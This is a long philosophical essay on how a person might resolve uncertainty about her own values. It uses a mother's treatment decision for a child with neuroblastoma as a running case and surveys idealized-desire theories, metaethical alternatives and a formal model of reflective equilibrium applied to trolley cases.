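# How to Work Out What to Value When One's Own Values Are Uncertain

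## What it means to be uncertain about one's own values

Value uncertainty is uncertainty about what to care about for its own sake. It differs from uncertainty about how the world is or how to get something one already wants. People face it when they choose a medical treatment or a career, and governments do when they set policy. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several ways of resolving it: gathering more information, balancing particular judgments against general principles, seeking new experience, talking with other people, predicting what a wiser version of oneself would want, and reflecting together as a society over a long time. They disagree about whether such methods uncover an existing answer or create one.

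In *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues discuss a three-year-old girl with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Doctors have given her a stem cell transplant, which can itself cause considerable suffering, and the cancer has come back. Suppose her mother must now say whether they should try again.

A mother deciding on treatment for her seriously ill daughter may not know the facts, such as how likely a second transplant is to work after the first has failed. She may be sure that her daughter should come home and be free of pain, but not know how to arrange it. Or she may know exactly what she cares about but face a conflict, because she wants her daughter to live longer and not to suffer, and no treatment gives both. She has value uncertainty if she doesn't know what to care about, for example whether extra months of life are worth having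 for their own sake if the child spends them in pain, or whether the parents' own need not to lose her should count for anything.

### Telling it apart from its neighbors

A rough way to tell value uncertainty from ignorance of the facts is to ask whether the doubt would remain if all the facts were known. Hermerén and colleagues say that it can. They borrow an example from the philosopher Thomas Magnell about antibiotics, which help the patient who takes them but also breed resistant bacteria. A doctor may know the consequences of a prescription well enough and still not know how to rank the patient against the people for whom the drug will later not work.

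The test has a weakness, because learning facts sometimes changes what people care about. The essay *Value uncertainty* imagines Betty, who gives no weight to the wellbeing of octopuses but would if she learned more about their neurology and behavior. She may already care about every creature that can suffer, and would only be learning that octopuses can. Or she may have no such general concern, and learning about octopuses would give her a new one. She would behave the same way in either case, and might not know herself which had happened.

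Conflict between values is harder to distinguish from uncertainty about them. The same essay describes Dana, who values both the greatest total welfare and absolute respect for people's rights. Dana may waste her time asking which of the two she "really" holds, when she holds both. That seems right, but Hermerén and colleagues define value uncertainty in a way that covers part of Dana's trouble. They count a person as uncertain at a given time if she has a set of values and cannot decide how they rank, or how much more one matters than another. The two accounts are compatible, because Dana can know which values she holds without knowing their weights. She faces a painful choice but no uncertainty if she knows how much each value counts with her, but if she cannot tell which should give way, she is uncertain about her values even though she knows she holds both.

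Value uncertainty also differs from a weak will. If the mother had decided to stop treatment but could not bring herself to tell the doctors, she would need resolve. Someone who cannot reconcile competing values needs reflection and clarification, for which willpower is no substitute. John Dewey and James Tufts drew this distinction in 1936, as London and Mohseni (2025) recount in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. The philosopher Isaac Levi gave two reasons why reconciliation might fail. A person may have too little time, or there may be no single correct rate at which to trade one value for another. London and Mohseni add that some ethical theories forbid the trade even where a person could make it. Kantians, for instance, hold that putting a price on a rational being violates its dignity. More time helps only with the first of these three difficulties.

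Hermerén and colleagues also distinguish value uncertainty from moral uncertainty, by which they mean doubt about which ethical theory to apply, such as utilitarianism or a theory of human rights. The girl's mother can be uncertain about her values even if she has never heard of either theory.

### Doubt and fluctuation

Value uncertainty is something a person has at a given moment. Hermerén and colleagues use "value instability" for a change over time in how a person ranks her values or how far apart she places them. A mother who is certain in the morning that treatment should stop, and equally certain in the evening that it should continue, has unstable values but isn't uncertain at either time. Another might remain equally unsure for weeks. In cases like the girl's, uncertainty and instability often occur together. Hermerén and colleagues write that after repeated relapses, people's view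 of the right decision may change from one hour to the next although they have learned nothing new.

Sometimes a person's values seem to change when only their effect on action has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of someone who wants a child, Cecilia, to do well. This person may be readier to act for her when in a good mood than in a low one, or when wide awake than when sleepy. More plausibly, the wish stays constant while its effect on action varies. Similarly, the parents in Hermerén and colleagues' paper who, after a bad day at work, let their children watch television too late are neglecting a value they still hold.

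Real changes in a person's values need not be improvements. *Value uncertainty* separates what a person will value in the future from what she would value if she knew more. It lists misinformation about immigrants, imitation of attractive or high-status people, and shifts in hormone levels as causes that bear only on the first. So the girl's mother cannot settle her doubt simply by waiting to see what she comes to want, because she will still have to ask whether the resulting attitude deserves any trust.

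### Desires, and desires about desires

A person who is unsure of her values may, most obviously, be unsure of her desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure in the thing, to its seeming good, or to the way it draws attention. The philosopher Dennis Stampe objected to the most widely held theory with the case of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault. Nerves may dispose her to serve that way even though she does not want to double-fault.

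People cannot simply infer their own desires from their behavior. *Value uncertainty* gives the example of a student who always studies at the last minute, who might like the stress or might just give too little weight to the future. The essay compares the problem to fitting a curve through too few points, because many different sets of values are compatible with the same behavior.

A desire is intrinsic if a person wants something at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it as a means to something else. One desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Value uncertainty is about what a person wants for its own sake.

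Even an intrinsic desire may be one that a person would rather not have. In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt introduced the term "second-order desire" for a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Course notes from Pomona College set out his cases. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients has a second-order desire, but he does not want the craving to move him to take the drug. Frankfurt called a second-order desire a "second-order volition" only when a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. A "wanton" addict also wants the drug and may have conflicting desires, but has no preference about which of them he acts on.

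This suggests that a person's values, unlike her mere wants, are the desires she endorses. David Lewis built a theory of value on a similar idea, in which valuing something involves desiring, for its own sake, to desire it. The proposal explains why the unwilling addict does not value the drug, but it is less helpful to someone who is unsure what she values. The Pomona notes raise two questions about it. One is why we should stop at the second order, since a person can also have desires about her second-order desires. The other is whether the higher desire always reflects what someone really wants. Consider a man who wants to paint but also wants to be rid of that desire, because his upbringing taught him to be ashamed of it. It is far from clear that the second desire has more authority than the first, and the fact that it is higher-order does not settle the question.

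### What could make an answer right

If the mother can get the answer wrong, something must make it wrong. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Anti-realism denies this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides it into three positions. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgments are not attempts to state truths, so "stealing is wrong" is more like a cry of disapproval. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are attempts to state truths but always fail, because the world contains no moral properties. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think they depend on minds. The entry illustrates this kind of dependence with a diamond, which would consist of carbon whatever people thought, but whose price of a thousand dollars depends on what they think.

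People can be mistaken about a price, and anti-realism likewise leaves room for moral knowledge and moral error. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines values as exactly those things that people like us would tend to value if the conditions for valuing were ideal. This definition reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, but our current views about value can still be wrong, because our present conditions may be far from ideal. A person's idealized values are what she would value after some specified improvement, such as having more information or fewer confusions. Idealizing subjectivism is the view that these idealized values determine what is valuable for her.

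Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* sorts the possibilities by what there is to discover about values. The second column of the table gives his label for each.

| What may be the case | Dai's label | What reflection is then for |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about what everyone should value exist, and most intelligent beings find them and come to share similar preferences | Realist and internalist | Tracking a truth |
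| Such facts exist and can motivate, but the part of the mind that finds them lacks full control, so beings end up with compromises | Realist and externalist | Tracking a truth, and settling how far to follow it |
| No such facts exist, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into coherent preferences | Relativist | Discovering oneself by the correct method |
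| No correct method exists either, but each person's reflection converges | Subjectivist | Discovering oneself |
| Reflection diverges, though there are still facts about rationality | Moral anti-realist | Making oneself |
| No normative facts exist, even about what is rational | Normative anti-realist | Making oneself, with no fixed standard of rationality |

Dai uses "anti-realist" more narrowly than the Stanford entry, which would also count his subjectivist.

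If there are facts about what everyone should value, a person could reflect for a lifetime, reach firm and consistent views, and still be wrong. Realism holds that such facts exist, but it doesn't guarantee that we can discover them. As the Stanford entry notes, facts that don't depend on our minds are the ones all of us could be wrong about.

If instead each person's reflection converges, firm and consistent views are enough. The mother's answer is already implicit in her psychology, and a good process brings it out undistorted. Dai's relativist alternative is stricter. Dai told a commenter that, on this view, there are right and wrong ways to reflect, so someone could reach a stable state and still have values that are wrong for them.

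In Dai's example of divergence, the values a person ends up with might depend on whether she drank a cup of coffee before she started reflecting, or on the order in which she met the philosophical arguments. In that case there is no single result for her to find. Choosing how to reflect is part of choosing what to value, and she makes herself as she does it. Whether people are like this is at least partly an empirical question. One test would be to send the same person through the same reflection twice, changing only the order of the arguments, though nobody can do this with a lifetime of thought. Matching results would favor the view that she discovers her values, and different results would favor the view that she makes them.

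Someone who believes she is making herself may wonder why she should reflect carefully. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined two answers. One is a plain liking for systematic views. The other is the threat of a "money pump", in which a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up with what she started with, but less money. Carlsmith thinks both answers may have a role, but finds that they do not fully capture what matters to him in ethics.

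The essay *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* presents deferring to one's idealized values as a robust strategy under uncertainty about these metaethical questions. The strategy is appealing because better thinking should help both with finding a truth and with finding oneself. It is weaker where reflection can lead to different conclusions, because a person may then have several idealized selves who disagree, leaving the person's values under-defined.

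### Five standards for a process

Since nobody has settled which of Dai's alternatives is true, it makes sense to compare procedures by standards that matter on most of them.

A good process for working out one's values corrects errors that the agent would recognize as errors. This recognition matters because no one can check the result against a known correct answer. *Value uncertainty* gives the small example of Alan, who refuses refried beans because they look like sewage but would change his mind if he tasted them. He could then say in his own terms what had been wrong with refusing them.

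It also resists hijacking by other people's purposes or by irrelevant influences. Even a choice of words can have this effect. Hermerén and colleagues give the example of the slogan "Yes to Life". Few people would call themselves against life, and those who adopt the slogan may not realize what it implies for women's health or for infants born with severe, multiple handicaps.

The result should not depend on accidents of order, such as Dai's cup of coffee. If reflection does diverge, no process can fully meet this standard, but one can still ask how much of the outcome was due to accident.

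People using a method to work out their values should be able to question its rules as well as the values they start with. If the method always favors the higher-order desire, for example, its answer would be that the ashamed painter should give up painting, and he would have no way to object within the method.

Finally, it has to let the agent act. The girl's mother cannot reflect for ten years, and refusing to decide would itself settle what happens to her daughter. She does not need to feel certain before she acts. Hermerén and colleagues warn that certainty in hard cases can lead to serious mistakes that people later regret, and that treating everyone involved as certain may misrepresent the situation.

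These standards conflict. Someone who never reconsiders his values is hard to manipulate, unaffected by the order in which he hears arguments, and quick to act, but he will never correct a mistake. Someone who questions every value, and then the method she used to question it, has the best chance of finding her errors but may never reach a decision.

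## Asking what one would want with full information

The sick girl's mother might try to settle her doubt by asking what she would want if she knew everything relevant to the choice. She would know whether a second transplant would work, what the treatment would be like for her daughter, and how she would feel about either decision ten years later. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) cites a version of this idea by the Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick, who identified the good with what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," of getting it.

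Idealizing subjectivism turns this into a theory of what makes things valuable. On Carlsmith's definition, something is valuable for its own sake to a person if and only if, and because, she would have the right sort of attitude toward it after some idealization procedure. The word "because" distinguishes this view from moral realism. A realist could agree that a fully informed mother would want whatever is truly best, since she would know what that was. But the realist treats her informed wish as evidence of the right answer, while the idealizing subjectivist thinks the wish makes the answer right.

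### How the proposals work

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call something right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them vividly. Because any such observer would react the same way, the answer is supposed to be the same for everyone. The test is therefore an awkward fit for the mother, who is partly unsure what she herself cares about. It is also hard to carry out, because imagining how one would react if omniscient is much harder than trying to be impartial.

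In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed that a person test her own desires through what he called "cognitive psychotherapy". She repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, and sees which desires survive, without anyone telling her what she ought to want. In the earlier example, the man who wants to paint but was brought up to be ashamed of it would repeatedly call to mind what painting is like, that it harms nobody, and that his shame began with his parents' disapproval. The shame would pass Brandt's test if it persisted and count as irrational if it faded.

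A desire for anything can pass this test, as long as the facts do not change it. This keeps moral assumptions out of the procedure, but it also means that a stubborn enough phobia could count as rational. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related objection that Brandt confused conditioning with reasoning, and at best separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. This seems a fair complaint about his use of the word "rational". The painter might still want to know that his shame would fade, though he would have to decide for himself what to make of that.

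Simply asking what a fully informed person would want has another problem. LessWrong forum contributor crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up the session times. The fully informed version of him already knows the times, so he has no desire to look them up. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. Imagining a person fully informed removes their need to learn things, which most people have and which the question was supposed to take into account.

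Peter Railton avoided the fallacy by making the informed self an adviser. In his *Moral Realism* (1986), a dehydrated tourist named Lonnie can drink either milk or water. The blog post *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) explains that water would make him feel better and milk worse, whatever he believes or wants, and that he could learn this from experience. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual Lonnie to want in his actual situation, rather than which drink the informed Lonnie would want for himself. The informed Lonnie would want him to want water. Likewise, the filmgoer's adviser would want him to look up the times. Railton considered himself a realist because such facts do not depend on what Lonnie now thinks. They still depend on what an informed Lonnie would want, however, and Sobel counts Railton among the subjectivists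 about well-being.

Lewis's theory demands less knowledge. As Sobel reads it, Lewis's ideal valuer must be able to imagine the options with complete accuracy but need not know every truth. The mother would have to picture correctly what each course of treatment would involve, but she could remain ignorant of most of chemistry. Lewis left some details open, and he lists five questions that his definition raises, including who "we" are, the people whose dispositions count. Michael Smith (1989) applied the same pattern to rightness. He did not see this as a rival to Lewis's theory, because he thought an account of rightness should be derived partly from an account of value. Sobel suggests that in his later work Smith may have had a different reason for idealizing, which is that a person who forms her desires in the light of accurate information is more rational.

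### What information can correct

Carlsmith lists eight people whose present attitudes seem open to correction.

| Present attitude | What would change it |
|---|---|
| A man wants his new puppy to be happy | Learning that it is a robot with no consciousness, built by mischievous aliens |
| A woman feels passionately about a cause | Learning that her feelings come from wanting to impress a friend and fit in |
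| A woman tries to raise people's average welfare | Learning more about the counterintuitive implications, after which she would aim at total welfare |
| A man prefers a grand piano to a $10,000 donation against malaria, though he knows the donation would save several lives in expectation | Imagining those lives more vividly |
| A man trapped by a boulder does not want to cut off his hand, though he will otherwise die | Stepping back and reflecting calmly |
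| A woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays for each swap | Reflecting on her losses, after which she would put New York first and Los Angeles last |
| A man thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save a suit, permissible to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ morally | Having to drop one of these beliefs, in which case he would drop the last |
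| A woman wants a co-worker to suffer | Giving weight to her existing wish not to have this desire |

Only the puppy's owner is making a plain factual mistake. He wants a conscious animal to be happy, but no such animal exists. Carlsmith says the other seven cases do not straightforwardly fit this pattern, and he worries that idealizing subjectivism gets much of its appeal from cases that do.

The woman with the cause does learn a fact, but it is about where her feelings came from. The cause may be just as good as she thought. To reject her feelings because of their origin, she must also believe that wanting to impress a friend is a bad reason to care about something. She could instead be grateful to the friend.

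The man who wants the piano already knows what his money could do, but perhaps only as a statistic. Sobel counts an accurate impression of what an option would be like as a kind of fact, so by that standard the man may still lack some information. But he could also picture more vividly the pleasure of playing the piano every evening for thirty years. Picturing either option more vividly makes him favor it, so he needs some view about how to divide his attention.

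With full information, the traveler can see that her preferences lose her money, but not which of the three to abandon, since reversing any one of them would stop the losses. The man with the suit has the same problem with his three beliefs. The man under the boulder has all the information he needs and lacks only calm. Most people would agree that he should trust his calmer self, because otherwise he will die. But as Carlsmith points out, it is less obvious why calm judgments should in general have more authority than heated ones. For example, a parent who considered her daughter's suffering with complete detachment might be overlooking something.

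The woman who wants her co-worker to suffer is not missing any information. She has two desires, and one of them, a second-order desire, is about the other. Sobel notes Smith's argument that theories which follow David Hume in basing reasons on desires cannot explain why the second-order desire should take priority if the other is stronger.

Hume held that facts alone cannot determine what a person should want for its own sake. Carlsmith points out that if Hume is right, even perfect knowledge cannot determine this. Proposals for idealizing a person's values therefore add vividness, calm, consistency or respect for second-order desires to full information, but choosing among these additions already requires a judgment about value. If a person tries to make that choice by asking what her idealized self would choose, she faces a regress, because she must first decide how to idealize herself.

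### Comparing whole lives

The adviser also has to understand the options, some of which are entire ways of living. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) concluded that the approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and the co-author reconstruct his argument, some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In Sobel's example, someone who has already kissed many people cannot find out what a kiss would have been like if it had been her first.

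The adviser might live the lives one after another, forgetting each before she starts the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel considered this the most plausible arrangement but still inadequate. Suddenly remembering a life, from an outlook shaped by many others, may be very unlike living it. The process might also drive the adviser insane. Even if she stayed sane, she might become so used to a superior existence that she would think her original self better off dead, much as people might judge their own lives after severe brain damage. She might think this even if the original life was going reasonably well. And since her outlook would keep changing, there would be a different adviser for every moment, with no obvious way to choose between them when they disagreed.

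Connie Rosati's 1995 objection concerns the adviser's character. Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains it by contrast with choosing ice cream. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of deliberate insensitivity to them is also deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, and it normally takes a particular sort of person to appreciate either life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

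Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the argument applies only to theories that require the adviser to know everything about the options. If "full information" meant everything that this particular person is capable of knowing, Rosati might be able to accept the theory. This weaker requirement seems right, but it leaves a problem. If someone cannot take in both lives, different informed versions of her may recommend different ones, and her values may then be under-defined on the choices that trouble her most.

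crazy88 and the co-author consider another reply, in which many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, vote and bargain with one another. None of them needs to lose her memory, and the voting provides a way to combine their views. None of them has lived every life either, so each may misjudge the lives she has missed. If most of the possible lives would drive a person mad, a random selection could also produce a parliament of the insane. The two writers grant that such flaws may be fatal to a definition of value, which has to give the right answer in every case. A method for finding out what someone values can tolerate some error. The mother needs only a better answer than the one she has now, so Sobel's and Rosati's objections do much less damage to her practice of asking the question than to the theory that the answer constitutes value.

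### Why idealize at all?

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who denies independent facts about value should consult idealized desires at all. Sobel reports that Enoch used a watch as a comparison. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and repairs would be pointless. Similarly, it makes sense to improve a person's desires if they are a way of detecting what is good. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), James Griffin thinks it reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. Someone who agrees that desires should follow value can explain why desires need correcting. Idealizing subjectivists can't use this explanation, because they think that desires make things good.

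Enoch concludes that theorists who base value on desires face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to give authority to people's actual desires, but people often want things that are bad for them. Idealized desires give more plausible results, but the good reasons for preferring them seem to assume independent facts about value. Enoch adds that getting the right answers isn't enough to justify the theory, because one could construct many different theories that fit the same answers.

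Lewis had pointed to the ordinary practice of trying to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether we would like it. Enoch answers that people do this because they implicitly believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent facts. He concedes that his argument does not work against someone who openly revises our ordinary notion of value, keeping the parts that can be saved. This is a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories as roughly this kind of revision.

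Sobel's own reply seems stronger. He argues that the independent fact one has to get right is what the option would be like, which involves no judgment of its value. He imagines a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the two are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If she understood what it would really be like and still wanted it, her desire would be for the marriage itself. Similarly, someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best can clean her palate between samples and vary their order without knowing beforehand which flavor she ought to prefer.

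This gives an anti-realist a good reason to seek accurate information, but not to prefer calm to passion or second-order desires to first-order ones, so it justifies only part of what the proposals include. Carlsmith suggests another reason to want full information: someone who has it cannot be missing any fact about the world. This reason has the same limit, because she may have all the facts and still be torn.

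The ice cream case may also not involve values at all. Perhaps the taster wanted something enjoyable all along, and she learned from the samples only how to get it. Donald Hubin gives authority to a person's actual intrinsic desires and uses information only to find what would satisfy them. On his view, her disappointment with something she thought she wanted is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. If Hubin is right, full information mostly resolves uncertainty about means and leaves uncertainty about values unchanged. Enoch would challenge Hubin too, asking why intrinsic desires count when other desires do not.

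Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* replies to Sobel. Dale Dorsey has argued that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook how different its roles can be. He thinks subjectivism does require idealization, but not in the form most subjectivists suppose.

### The authority of an informed self

A person may have good reason to imagine an informed self and still not care what that self wants. Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In Norlin's account of Rosati's argument, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to feel their discomfort. Her informed self would need that empathy to understand the situation, and might then want her to stop. She may care no more about this than a person who hates chocolate would care what a chocolate-loving version of herself wants.

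Sarch (2010) rejects the premise that something can benefit a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments Rosati gives for it and finds that none succeeds. Rosati also objects that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations, although her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals can count among her motivations. The tactless friend might then have a reason to listen after all, if she wants to be kinder.

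Sobel thinks that advice need not match a person's present desires to be relevant to her. For example, visitors ask local people where to eat, and nobody finds it alienating to learn of a restaurant they would enjoy. The example is persuasive when the better-informed person has similar tastes, but less so when acquiring the information would change a person's tastes.

Carlsmith thinks that anyone with full information would need a memory and intellect far beyond any human's, although people tend to imagine an ordinary person who has read and traveled more. He therefore takes the extreme case of "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe his ideal world, where intricate patterns of light bounce between microscopic mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal in terms Joe would understand. He says it is a bit like happiness and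 a bit like abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

By assumption, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. That is little reason to defer to galaxy Joe, since some process could turn Joe into nearly anything. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding to euthanize a dog should consult a galaxy-brained being that had once been the dog. Few people would think so, even though that being knows far more than the dog. According to Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based theories is that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. Galaxy Joe's standards may be completely alien to Joe's ends.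 If they are, galaxy Joe's superior knowledge gives him no authority on the subjectivist's own grounds. A realist could still defer to him as someone likely to have found the truth.

Idealized selves might retain some authority even if they disagree with one another. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, and takes this to show that doing so would be a mistake for him. But he does not think he would have to obey his idealized selves even if they all agreed. A friend was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject such a self, because what he would become under certain conditions is only one more fact for him to respond to.

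Carlsmith often imagines an adviser who is a "ghost" that can go anywhere in space and time and watch how different choices would turn out, but isn't much more intelligent than he is. He trusts the ghost more because it is less ideal and he can understand it. The girl's mother could similarly ask what she would want if she had spent a year with families whose children had gone through a second transplant, and she would have some chance of understanding the answer.

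## Balancing particular judgments against general principles

More facts could not settle which of his three conflicting beliefs the man with the suit should give up. Reflective equilibrium, the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, is a way of making such choices without a better-informed adviser. A person starts from judgments she already makes, looks for general principles that would explain them, and revises both until they agree.

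### How the method works

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) recounts that Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to explain what justifies our rules of inference in logic. He answered that we amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" and used it to defend his theory of justice.

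Rawls started only from "considered judgments", which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* adds that he discarded judgments made with hesitation. These conditions would exclude most of what the sick girl's mother thinks in the hospital, because she is frightened, has more to lose than anyone except her daughter, and hesitates over the judgments that matter most.

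David Lewis was more permissive. He thought intuitions are simply opinions, and that a philosopher's task is to bring all her opinions into equilibrium. He seems to have been right, at least about including hesitant judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry imagines someone with far-right commitments who feels unsurely drawn to equality and liberty. If he discards his unsure judgments at the start, he loses the ones that might have led him to revise those commitments.

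Suppose the mother is fairly confident that giving her daughter the first transplant was right, even though it hurt her, and that it would be wrong to put a child through weeks of pain to gain a few days of life. The principle that parents should accept any treatment that might lengthen a child's life fits her first judgment but not her second. She could keep the principle and change her mind about the weeks of pain, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Or she could amend the principle to say that parents should accept a treatment only if its likely benefit to the child outweighs the suffering it causes her. The amended principle fits both judgments and also bears on the second transplant, about which she had no settled view. If it implies that she should refuse that transplant, and she can't accept this, she has to reconsider the principle or one of the judgments behind it.

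If she allows herself only minor corrections to her initial judgments, she will reach a narrow reflective equilibrium, which is a tidier version of the opinions she already had. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred a wide reflective equilibrium, in which she has also considered rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant background theories. These might include an account of what makes death bad for a child, or evidence about how well parents judge their children's pain. Every judgment is open to revision, and Michael DePaul allows for changes as sweeping as a conversion to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche. Completing the wide method would mean considering every relevant principle and argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and he compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals.

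Daniels also wanted the background theories to have some independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates why with someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and turns this into a principle of justice. She defends the principle with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together the theories do support her principle, but if she denies responsibility only because she thinks nobody should be very badly off, she has used the same judgment twice.

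### A model that a computer can run

Words such as "fit" and "balance" are vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) replaced them with exact rules in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. Their model mainly represents narrow reflective equilibrium, though its arguments can include fixed background theories.

The model requires a finite list of sentences about some topic, their negations, and the valid arguments that connect them. It also requires three weights and the agent's initial commitments, the sentences she accepts at the start. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the list. These sentences are its principles, and everything that follows from them is its content. The agent's commitments may contain a hidden contradiction, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation.

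The agent first chooses the theory that scores highest given her current commitments. She then chooses the commitments that score highest given that theory, and she repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie for the best score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. The process always ends, because there are only finitely many combinations and the score never falls. Beisbart and colleagues call the score the achievement function:

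Z = αA × A + αS × S + αF × F

The weights αA, αS and αF add up to 1 and apply to the following measures, where N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Account (A): how well the theory matches the commitments | 1 − (D/N)² | D adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or does not imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the agent has no commitment |
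| Systematicity (S): how much the theory covers with few principles | 1 − ((p − 1)/c)² | p is the number of principles, and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content |
| Faithfulness (F): how far the agent has kept her initial commitments | 1 − (L/N)² | L is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed; new commitments cost nothing |

### How the weights can change the answer

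*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) applies the model to four sentences from the philosophical debate about trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people.

1. A judge may not have an innocent person put to death on false charges, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one workman instead of five.
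3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The agent initially accepts sentences 1, 2 and 3. Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3, and so would explain them, but it contradicts sentence 2. She might adopt sentence 4 and decide that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Or she might keep all three judgments, treat each as a principle, and reject sentence 4.

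| | Adopts sentence 4, reverses sentence 2 | Keeps sentences 1 to 3, rejects sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Z with weights αA = 0.55, αS = 0.35, αF = 0.10 | **0.9938** | 0.9125 |
| Z with weights αA = 0.60, αS = 0.05, αF = 0.35 | 0.9781 | **0.9875** |

If she adopts sentence 4, she reverses one initial commitment on a list of four sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375. If she keeps her judgments, she needs three principles to cover the four sentences, so systematicity is 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75. She condemns the bystander who diverts the trolley under Freivogel's weights (the first row of scores) but continues to approve of him under the weights in the last row, even though she has the same information about the case.

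Both positions are perfectly coherent, with account equal to 1 in each, so the weight on account doesn't affect which scores higher. The position that reverses her judgment scores higher whenever the weight on systematicity is more than a quarter of the weight on faithfulness.

Beisbart and colleagues leave open how the weights should be set. The method itself may require particular weights, or they may depend on the topic. Each person might also choose her own, but then the method gives little specific advice and may seem arbitrary. This is a problem for anyone uncertain about her values, because how much to care about simple principles, compared with loyalty to one's earlier judgments, is partly a question of value. Carlsmith considered a plain liking for systematic views as one reason to reflect. The strength of that liking can determine whether the model's result permits killing one person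 to save five.

### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on a list of seven sentences. When they tried 500 random sets of initial commitments, 95% of the runs ended at a global optimum, meaning that no other combination of theory and commitments scored higher. When they varied the weights instead, 88% reached one. In one example, the agent began with contradictory commitments and resolved the contradiction by giving up the one that fitted worst with the others. In another, two theories did equally well and the agent had to choose between them at random.

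In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran simulations on 200 randomly generated sets of arguments, with many combinations of weights. About 76% of the original model's end points were global optima, but these made up only 49% of all global optima. The original model requires the agent to compare every possible theory and then every possible set of commitments, whereas Goodman described a more piecemeal process. In a version where the agent changes her view of only one sentence at a time, 33% of the end points were global optima. The sentences in these simulations have no content, so the percentages don't carry over to people, but they do suggest how someone who makes only small adjustments could settle on a position that a larger change would improve.

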